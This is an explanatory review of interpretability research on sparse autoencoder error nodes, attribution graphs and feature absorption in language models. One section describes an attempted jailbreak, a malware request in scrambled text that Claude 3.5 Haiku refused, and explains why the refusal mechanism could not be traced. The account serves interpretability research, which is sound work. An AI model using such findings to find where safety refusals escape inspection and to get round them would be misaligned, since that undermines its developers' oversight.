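Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the main subject is singular or plural. For the two prompts above, they track the metric

m = log P("go") − log P("goes")

which equals the logit difference between the two verbs. It should be negative for "The girl…" and positive for "The girls…".

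The researchers then use SAEs to rewrite the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer, and keep the errors. They can now change each latent and each error separately, so they treat each one as a node in a graph. The same latent at two token positions counts as two nodes.

To find out how much a node matters, they use activation patching, overwriting its value on one prompt (the clean one) with its value on the other (the patch). The resulting change in the metric is the node's indirect effect:

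IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to its patch value) − m(clean prompt)

If m is −3 on "The girl…" and rises to −2.2 when one node takes its value from "The girls…", that node's indirect effect is 0.8. An error node has no parts to swap individually, so swapping it replaces the whole error vector.

Running the model again for every node would take far too long, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the metric changes as a node's value changes:

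IE(a) ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) · (patch value − clean value)

This estimate, called attribution patching, covers all nodes with two forward passes and one backward pass. It tends to be too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used a slower version, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two values.

Finally, they average each node's effect over many pairs of prompts and keep the nodes whose average effect is larger in magnitude than a threshold. They select connections between nodes similarly. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

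For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers set the threshold so that the circuit was small enough to label by hand, which left 223 nodes. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the word "that", which opens the relative clause. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in the subject's number, and further latents promote singular or plural verbs. Gemma also has latents that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is plural. The researchers could group the error nodes only by their position in the network or by the latents around them.

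Even an incomplete circuit of this kind can contain the cause of a failure and help researchers correct it. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier relied heavily on gender, so it got only 67.7% of professions right on balanced test data. Its circuit contained 46 latents, and the researchers judged 43 of them irrelevant to the profession. When they set those 43 to zero and retrained the classifier on the same biased data, its accuracy rose to 95.0%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

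### How much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues replace every node outside it with that node's average value over the dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. The averages preserve what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, but erase whether this particular subject is singular or plural. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

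F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric when only the circuit keeps its real values, and m(∅) is the metric when every node has its average value. Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 6, the fully averaged model favours it by 1 and the circuit favours it by 3.5. Faithfulness is then 2.5/5, or 0.5.

The 223-node circuit scored just 0.21. Larger circuits scored higher, and about 500 nodes were enough to explain most of Gemma's performance on four agreement tasks. A circuit made of neurons needed about 50,000 of them to explain half of the performance. These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, because early layers process particular words and the test prompts used different words.

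The comparison with neurons overstates how well the latents do, since one error node can hold as much information as a whole layer's activation. So the researchers also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did some damage, but removing the ones for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well even a large circuit could perform.

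Part of the difference may come from the position of these nodes. The error in one MLP output affects only what that layer adds, whereas everything from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream. Removing a residual error node therefore limits later layers to what the latents at that point represent. The error nodes aren't enough for the task on their own either. Marks and colleagues found that removing a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even when they left every SAE error in place.

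In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Marks and colleagues also observed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. This suggests that some of the dependence on error nodes comes from the quality of the SAEs.

### An average that hides two groups of prompts

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues studied the same task in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a project from AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. They call their results preliminary and partial. They selected nodes with attribution patching and confirmed that removing residual error nodes did far more damage than removing the other two kinds. Faithfulness scores on individual prompts ranged from far below 0 to far above 1.

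Most of the extreme scores came from prompts where the model had little preference between the two verbs. The denominator m(M) − m(∅) is then close to zero, so a small change in the circuit's output produces a huge ratio. For example, if the full model favours the correct verb by 1.1, the averaged model by 1.0 and the circuit by 1.4, the faithfulness is 4. Averaging this with the 0.5 from the earlier prompt gives 2.25, although the circuit did only moderately well on the prompt where the model had a clear preference.

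Kutsyk and colleagues therefore kept only prompts on which the full model favoured the correct verb by more than 4 logits, which makes that verb at least 55 times as probable as the wrong one. This left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts. On these, the average faithfulness of a sample circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Few prompts scored near that average, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. The post does not identify what separates the two groups, and the circuit does not explain the model's correct answers in the second group.

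The drop does not apply directly to the scores that Marks and colleagues reported. They averaged the metric over prompts before dividing, so near-zero denominators distort the result much less. In the two-prompt example, averaging first gives 1.45/2.55, or about 0.57, instead of 2.25. Kutsyk and colleagues also used a different estimate to choose their nodes, and they make no claim about the original scores.

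*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much such choices matter. Its main example is a well-known GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original researchers reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced whole components with average values and treated each token position separately.

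Each of these choices affected the score. It rose when Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole components, and for one version of this test the median was well over 100%. It fell when they used values from another prompt instead of averages, or when they ignored token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one. The score also rose with the number of prompts they used to compute the averages. As in the grammar task, it was much higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

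These differences arise partly because each method of removal tests a slightly different task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by setting it to zero, which destroys information the program needs, but not if it is tested by swapping in its value from another input, which changes nothing. The grammar circuit's faithfulness score likewise measures how well the circuit distinguishes singular from plural subjects when the averages supply the rest of the sentence's structure.

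### What the error nodes do between layers 11 and 18

Kutsyk and colleagues next examined the residual error nodes at the last word of the relative clause ("hate" in the example), where the strongest error nodes are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0 to 25. In the published circuit, error nodes in the earlier layers mostly influence later error nodes. The error node at layer 17 strongly affects a latent for plural subjects at layer 18, which is the most important latent up to that point. After layer 18, the estimated effects of the error nodes drop sharply.

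The same part of the network mattered most when the researchers mean-ablated the error nodes in four consecutive layers at a time. Ablating those in layers 14 to 17 had the largest effect, and windows starting at layer 18 or later had very little. Removing all the error nodes in layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. As the researchers widened the range from layer 0 upwards, faithfulness mostly declined gradually, so several error nodes seem to share the effect. Backup components may have hidden some of the damage.

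They suspected that the error nodes hold unfinished steps in computing the latents at layer 18. This would be a form of cross-layer superposition, Anthropic's idea that a model can spread one feature's representation over several layers. Suppose layer 16 adds (2, 1) to the residual stream and layer 17 adds (1, −1). Their sum, (3, 0), lies along a direction in layer 17's dictionary. But after layer 16, the stream holds only (2, 1), which may match nothing in that layer's dictionary. An SAE trained on a single layer would then leave part of the unfinished feature in its error.

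To test the idea, Kutsyk and colleagues mean-ablated the residual error nodes at the last word in every layer up to 23, which left faithfulness at 0.13. They then restored the latents with the highest estimated effects to their values in the undisturbed model, apparently choosing the same number from each layer.

| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject latent at layer 18 | No improvement |
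| Top 25 at layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| Top 25 at layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Top 3 at layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The second row rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the error nodes matter only because they help compute the plural-subject latent. The other rows show that restoring a modest number of latents can make up for the missing errors. But this is less surprising in later layers, where the latents may already represent the answer. If the right values at layer 21 are enough to produce the correct verb, restoring them will work whatever the earlier error nodes contained.

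No set of restored latents made up for removing the final error node, at layer 25. The researchers had left the error nodes at layers 24 and 25 intact in the main experiment, partly because their hypothesis didn't apply so close to the output. The node at layer 24 was also the only one whose estimated effect was negative.

### Intermediate steps or unrealistic activations

The restoration results fit a less interesting explanation as well as they fit cross-layer superposition. Removing an error node may push the model out of distribution, so that later layers receive activations unlike any in training. Those layers would then compute the wrong values for the latents in layers 18 to 21, and restoring the right values would repair the output.

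The swapping experiments count against the explanation that changing the error nodes matters only because it takes the model out of distribution. Replacing an error node with the one from the paired prompt, which differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, shifts the model towards the other verb. Kutsyk and colleagues note that a node with the same value on every prompt would have an estimated effect of exactly zero, so these error nodes must contain something specific to the prompt. General damage could also weaken the model's preference and look like a shift towards the other verb. But the gradient estimates, which reflect the effect of a very small change, agreed closely with the effects of full swaps, and a very small change should not take the model out of distribution.

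Another result supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Setting the error nodes to zero should produce less realistic activations than setting them to their averages, but restoring latents worked better with zeroing, and faithfulness reached 1 when the top 100 latents in layers 16 to 19 were restored. Without any restoration, however, zeroing did more damage than averaging. The researchers take this as rough evidence that the error nodes also hold information shared by all the task's prompts.

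Information about the subject's number could be in the error nodes because the SAEs missed an ordinary feature, rather than because it is an intermediate step. Kutsyk and colleagues doubt this, because agreement is so common in English that about twelve SAEs in a row would be unlikely to miss the same feature. But these SAEs aren't independent tests, since each layer only adds to the same residual stream. SAEs trained in the same way on such similar activations could easily all miss the same feature, which would also explain why the error nodes connect mainly to each other.

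The SAE may also have the right latent but give it the wrong strength, which Engels and colleagues count as introduced error. If a plural latent should be at 5 and the SAE sets it to 4, the missing unit goes into the error node and pushes the model towards a plural verb. Gurnee reported in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* that SAE errors do unusual damage, and a commenter on the post tentatively suggested a similar explanation. If an SAE has learned roughly the right directions, small mistakes in their strengths should affect the output more than random changes do.

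Hua also tested whether the errors contain logical combinations of simpler features. He used statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine", and trained probes to detect combinations such as whether either the speaker is Alice or the statement is true, but not both. The probes found these combinations more easily in the SAE error at layer 19 than in the reconstruction. However, they also found the simple features more easily there, which the hypothesis did not predict. In a second experiment on other datasets, the error no longer had an advantage when he trained the probes by a better method, and the full residual stream gave the best results.

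### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could test whether the error nodes matter for the information they contain or only for keeping activations realistic. They could replace each error node with its average over prompts whose subject has the same grammatical number, and then with its average over prompts whose subject has the other number. Both replacements should be about equally unrealistic. If only realism matters, they should do similar damage, but if the errors contain the subject's number, only the second should make the model favour the wrong verb form. Repeating the test separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error would show which part holds the information.

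That would still not show that the errors are intermediate steps. To test this, Kutsyk and colleagues propose training a crosscoder on layers 11 to 19. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose latents each have a direction in several layers. They would look for crosscoder latents that match the important SAE latents at layers 18 and 19, and check whether the strength of these crosscoder latents in earlier layers rises and falls with the effects of the error nodes. They would then remove the error nodes and restore only these latents, to see whether this repairs the model more efficiently than restoring the top 25.

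The restoration step is the more informative part of the proposal, because a gradual rise in strength over several layers would not be enough by itself. Anthropic's researchers had already seen this pattern in a crosscoder and noted that a feature might form completely in one layer and then grow stronger in the next. Kutsyk and colleagues did not reach the restoration step because many latents in their crosscoders never became active and the reconstructions remained poor.

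## A refusal that could not be traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The agreement circuit summarises many similar sentences, and labelled latents carry part of its effect. On a single prompt, however, error nodes can account for nearly all of the relevant computation. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmful request written in scrambled text. The model did not fail, since it did what its developers intended, but the researchers couldn't find out how it had recognised the request.

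### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by training a cross-layer transcoder. At layer ℓ, the values of its latents are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream, W_ℓ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU is the threshold function that some SAEs also use. The predicted MLP output at a layer is the sum of what the active latents at that layer and earlier ones contribute to it. The training loss has the same two terms as an SAE's, added up over all layers.

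The researchers then substitute the predictions for the real MLP outputs and leave the attention layers unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors build up through the layers because each prediction depends on activations that earlier errors have changed. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose largest transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error.

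Because the replacement model so often gives a different answer from the original, it is a poor guide to how the original reached any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP's true output and its predicted output, and add that difference back as a fixed vector. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from that run. The result, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and logits as the original, but only on that prompt.

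The attribution graph describes this local replacement model. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error vectors and the logits of likely next tokens. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, the edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ d_s,ℓ)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and d_s,ℓ is the vector that s contributes to the MLP output of layer ℓ per unit of activation. The Jacobian matrix J_ℓ carries this vector forward to the layer and token position of t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The vector e_t is the direction t responds to, so its dot product with the incoming vector is the contribution to t. The sum runs over every layer from the layer of s to the last layer before t.

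Suppose s has an activation of 3 and contributes to only one layer. An attention head copies its vector to the position of t at half strength, and the dot product of the full-strength vector with e_t is 0.8. The edge is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. For an error node, the error vector replaces a_s and d_s,ℓ.

The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold. If t also receives 0.3 from a token and 2.5 from error nodes, its value is 4. The graph then accounts for all of t's activity, but more than 60% of it comes from error nodes, which have no interpretation.

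### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other node is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. N covers direct edges, N² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output logits and keep the highest-ranked ones, which together account for about 80% of the total. Among the edges into those nodes, they keep the ones responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep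 the graphs readable.

The same calculation shows how much of the output can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from a labelled latent and 25% from an error node, and that latent gets 60% of its input from prompt tokens and 40% from another error node. Prompt tokens then account for 75% × 60% = 45% of the influence on the output, and error nodes for the other 55%, even though most of the output's direct input comes from the labelled latent.

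The share that starts at tokens is called the replacement score. For one prompt about patent examiners, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, while one built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.37. The cross-layer version has shorter paths, so error nodes can enter at fewer places. On an analogy about capital cities, its average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer version.

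### The scrambled request

The prompt was a request for malware, written with jumbled letters and misplaced capitals. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as an attempted jailbreak. Haiku refused, and latents related to refusal were active on the tokens that introduce its reply. The researchers tried to follow the edges back from these latents, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to its origin.

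A trace can continue through a latent because the latent's direction e_t determines which earlier nodes contributed to it, but an error vector has no such direction. Researchers obtain the error vector by subtraction after running the model, and the local replacement model treats it as a constant. The real MLP layer computed the missing part from its input, but it used neurons that the transcoder has replaced, so the graph has no edges leading into the error node. Researchers also can't label the node as they would a latent, by comparing the texts on which it is active, because an error vector belongs to a single layer and token of one prompt.

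Transcoders tend to make larger errors on unusual inputs because they are trained to keep their average error low on their training text. A transcoder has a limited number of latents, so it does best by using them for common patterns. Jumbled words break into token sequences that are rare in ordinary text, so few latents may fit them. Ameisen and colleagues say the many error nodes may therefore be unsurprising. Comparing the errors on plain and scrambled versions of the same requests would test this explanation.

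Other work by the team explains part of the mechanism behind Haiku's refusals. Its latents for harmful requests receive input from latents for many specific kinds of harm. In the scrambled case, we don't know how Haiku got from the jumbled tokens to recognising what the user wanted. One layer may do most of the decoding, or many layers may share it. The graph can't show which, so the cause of the refusal is unlocalised.

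An experiment like the one on the grammar circuit could narrow down the cause of the refusal. Researchers could replace the error vectors on the scrambled tokens with those from a harmless request, scrambled in the same way and with the same number of tokens. If Haiku then complied, the original error vectors would contain information it needs to recognise the harm. Repeating the swap a few layers at a time would show where that information matters most.

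### Fixed attention patterns

Error nodes mark where a trace is incomplete, but a graph can also miss the cause of an output when the reconstruction error is small. Because Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns, the edges in their graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

In a simple example, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". Earlier research on small models found attention heads that attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word. But Haiku's graph only has edges from latents for the earlier "Sally" to latents for saying "Sally". It doesn't show that "Sally" was the right token to copy because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

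The same problem affected Haiku's correct answer to the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Ameisen and colleagues later found three latents that seem to be active on the correct options of such questions, and interventions showed that these latents are crucial to the answer. The researchers suspect that attention uses them to select the option, but say the details involve a lot of conjecture. Haiku might instead tag "B" and "1945" with a shared vector and use the tag to find the letter. If Haiku had chosen 1776, the graph would probably have traced the answer to the letter A in the same way, without explaining the mistake.

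Attention is hard to add to the graph because an attention score depends on a product of two activations, one from the current token and one from an earlier token. The score therefore has to be divided among pairs of latents. With about 235 active latents per token, as in Haiku's largest transcoder, each attention head would have about 55,000 pairs of latents for every pair of tokens.

The tests researchers use to check a graph can miss the same influences. When Ameisen and colleagues change a latent to see whether the graph predicted the effect, they normally keep the attention patterns fixed. If the latent acts mainly by changing those patterns, both the graph and the test will show little effect.

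### Latents that matter because they are inactive

An inactive latent has an activation of a_s = 0, so all of its outgoing edges are zero and the graph leaves it out, even though its inactivity may have caused the output. Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer a question, and other latents suppress these when the question concerns a familiar person or fact. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" latents inactive.

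Researchers can add an inactive latent to a graph, but they first have to know which of the millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and looking for latents that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works if the researcher can think of the right comparison. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing active latents one at a time to see which inactive ones become active.

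Better reconstruction would not solve this problem. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the activations on that prompt, so even a transcoder with no error would produce a graph without it.

### Whether the replacement works in the same way

Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the local replacement model computes its output in the same way as the original model. Adding the error vectors does not guarantee it. Suppose two numbers in a model, u and v, are always equal in the training text. The model computes u + v, while the transcoder has learned 2u. When u and v are 3, both methods give 6, the error is zero, and the graph attributes the whole result to u. If a researcher then sets v to 0, the model gives 3 but the transcoder still gives 6.

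Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew substantially over later layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. The researchers suspect that the errors in size are partly due to the local replacement model keeping the rescaling factors fixed.

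The graphs did better on a narrower test. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each latent individually and measured how much this affected later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. In many of their case studies, increasing or suppressing groups of latents also had the results they expected.

These successes are weaker evidence than they may seem. With attention fixed, a change to one latent is almost certain to affect the latents it connects to directly, so the informative results are the effects further along the path. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers in which an intervention had the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often didn't change the output, so they had to use negative multiples of the original values. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

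Cross-layer transcoders can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph reduced to latents in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents also reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

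### Open tools and replications

For the first few months, outsiders had no ready-made way to check these results on other models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library and a website for exploring the graphs, initially for small Gemma and Llama models. By the time Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues described the library in *circuit-tracer* (2025), it worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

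One of their examples is a successful trace of Gemma 2 2B completing "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The graph includes latents for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers multiplied those latents by −4 and added latents for California at ten times their usual strength, Gemma's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. In the scrambled case, researchers had no labelled latents to change at the corresponding step.

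Hanna and colleagues also list fixed attention and error nodes as limitations of their library. They point out that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusals and jailbreaks systematically, so it isn't known how often traces like the one for Haiku's refusal fail.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind compared their experiences with the method in 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, including intermediate steps like Texas. But they write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. They also found that transcoders can break up geometric structure in a model's activations, as seems to happen when models add numbers.

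The collaboration tried several ways to reduce the influence of error nodes. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, but not dramatically higher. Adding a linear connection to each per-layer transcoder reduced its reconstruction error but did not significantly improve the graphs. The researchers suggest that the extra connection may pass on errors from earlier layers.

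In another experiment, they fine-tuned transcoders so that a GPT-2 without error vectors would make the same predictions as the original. This brought the predictions closer, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but hardly changed the share of unexplained variance. The output also became slightly harder to trace, as the share of influence starting at error nodes rose from about 28% to 30% (a drop in replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705).

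*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents a method for finding the low-dimensional signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token. Such methods could help with the multiple-choice question, where attention determined the choice, but they would be less useful for the scrambled request, where the trace ended at MLP errors.

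### Error nodes in work from 2026

Later studies show that the graphs can help with a real failure when enough of the relevant latents are available. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" where it was needed, but smaller ones often wrote "a".

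Even some models that performed poorly had latents for the planned noun in their graphs. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these latents by five on prompts that a model had got wrong, the model chose "an" much more often. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer of these latents active when they failed than when they succeeded. A graph of one failed prompt would not have shown this difference, because it includes only active latents.

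It can be unclear whether a missing latent reflects a gap in the model or in the transcoder. In a related task, Qwen3 had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving a number. Latents for the number 1 were more common than latents for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen say that the model may represent small numbers specially, or that the transcoders may have missed the latents for larger ones.

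They report how much of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through the planning latents. This differs from the share of influence that starts at error nodes, which would show how much of the computation is left untraced in the graph. Papers from 2026 differ in how they present error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generation, includes them in its graphs but leaves them out of an illustration. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its nodes as token embeddings, active latents and output logits, with no error nodes. A diagram without error nodes may show a clear path to the output even if most of the influence comes from elsewhere. It is unclear whether any AI company's 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, gives the share of influence that starts at error nodes.

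## First-letter latents that miss some of their words

An error node marks where a dictionary has missed something. But a dictionary can obscure the cause of an output even when it reconstructs the activation perfectly, because a latent may be inactive on inputs that its label seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found many such latents in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a simple spelling task. Gemma 2 2B usually does this task correctly, so the failure is in the explanation of its behaviour.

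### Finding a latent for each letter

The prompts contain a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and end with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Each word is a single token, so the model doesn't receive the letters separately and must have learned during training that the token for "dog" starts with D. The researchers recorded the residual stream at this token.

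A linear probe for each letter of the alphabet provided an independent test of whether an activation encodes a token's first letter. The probes were trained on 80% of the tokens and tested on the other 20%. They then served as the standard for judging the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents at each layer.

For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction (the direction it responds to) was most similar to the direction of the probe. One or two latents usually stood out clearly. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision, the share of a latent's active tokens that really start with the letter, with recall, the share of all tokens starting with the letter on which the latent is active:

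F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

None of the SAEs matched the probes. When few latents were active per token (a low L0), the letter latents were rarely wrong but missed many words. At a high L0, they identified more words but also made more false identifications. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

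### The word "short"

Latent 6510 of one layer 3 SAE appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, which would mean it misses about a third of S-words if it were never wrong when active. It misses "short", although Gemma can spell the word and a probe correctly classifies it as starting with S. The active latent on this token is 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT".

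The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 does.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn, keeping the reconstruction error in place, and measured the drop in the difference between the correct letter's logit and the average logit of the other 25 letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

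Latent 1085 might have mattered for a reason unrelated to the S direction, such as the meaning of "short". To check, the researchers removed only the part of the latent that lies outside the probe's S direction. This no longer had a significant effect, so the part along the S direction produces the answer. A probe alone could not have shown this, because it can find information that the model never uses.

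The latent for "short" has thus absorbed the role of the latent for S, which misses this word just as the latent for US cities misses New York. The ablation would lead a researcher to a latent labelled "short", a label that does not refer to spelling.

The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, this had a substantial effect on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern if the unaffected words had their own latents encoding their first letter, though the pattern could have other causes.

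### Separating splits from absorption

A latent that responds to only some of the tokens starting with a given letter isn't always misleading. In one SAE at layer 0, latent 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to tokens that start with a capital "L". This feature splitting does little harm here because anyone can find both latents and interpret them together. Words that both latents miss are a bigger problem.

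To find out how many latents share a letter, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only k latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty on large weights, then fitted a new probe to the k latents with the largest weights. They measured the F1 score as they raised k from 1 to 15. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent made much difference. They counted a latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03, and report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

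They then looked at the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of a letter's split latents were inactive. For up to 200 of these tokens per letter, they estimated the effect of removing each active latent, using integrated gradients, as in the work on the grammar circuit. A token counted as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1 logit larger than that of the runner-up. The rate is

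absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the split latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 have a dominant latent of this kind, then the absorption rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

Chanin and colleagues consider this an underestimate. The measure leaves out words for which several latents share the role, and words for which the letter latent is only weakened. But it is looser than the test on "short" in one respect, because it doesn't remove the probe's direction from the latent. A word latent could pass even if it affects the answer through some other direction. The similarity threshold does little to prevent this, since two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions often have a similarity of about 0.02. Such cases are probably uncommon, because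 most of the absorbing latents had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15.

The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so changes at the word's position no longer affect that answer.

The researchers tested hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and several they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every SAE showed some absorption, and the rate rose with width and sparsity. A wider dictionary captures more features and a sparser one gives shorter descriptions, so both changes look like improvements unless someone checks whether the latents match their labels.

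### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose that 10% of tokens start with S and that 1% are the word "short". The feature "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is its child, because the child never occurs without the parent. A dictionary can represent them with two separate latents, or it can let the child's latent carry both features:

| | Active on other S-words (9% of tokens) | Active on "short" (1% of tokens) | Active latents per token |
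|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | Parent | Parent and child | 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 |
| Absorption | Parent | Child only | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |

Absorption saves 0.01 active latents per token, which is exactly how often the child occurs. It does not make the reconstruction any worse. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a whole range of solutions between the two. Let f₁ be the direction of the parent and f₂ that of the child, perpendicular and each of length 1, and let δ be a number from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents are then

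parent: responds to f₁ − δf₂ and adds f₁

child: responds to f₂ and adds f₂ + δf₁

On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which equals f₁ + f₂. On any other S-word, the activation is f₁ and only the parent latent is active, so the reconstruction is f₁. The error is zero in both cases for any δ.

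If p₁₁ is the probability that parent and child occur together and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the average sum of the two latents' values is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.01 and p₁₀ = 0.09, this is 0.11 when δ is 0 and 0.10 when δ is 1. A penalty on the latents' values therefore pushes δ towards 1.

The proof allows the child's direction to be longer than 1, but many SAEs fix the length of every direction. At full absorption, the child's direction has length √2, so rescaling it to length 1 would raise the latent's value from 1 to about 1.41. The average penalty would then be 0.09 + 0.014, or about 0.104, which is still below 0.11. If the penalty is instead a fixed amount for each active latent, absorption gives the full reduction. In a TopK SAE, a latent that is not needed on "short" leaves room for another one, which can reduce the error. The researchers also found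 absorption in a TopK SAE.

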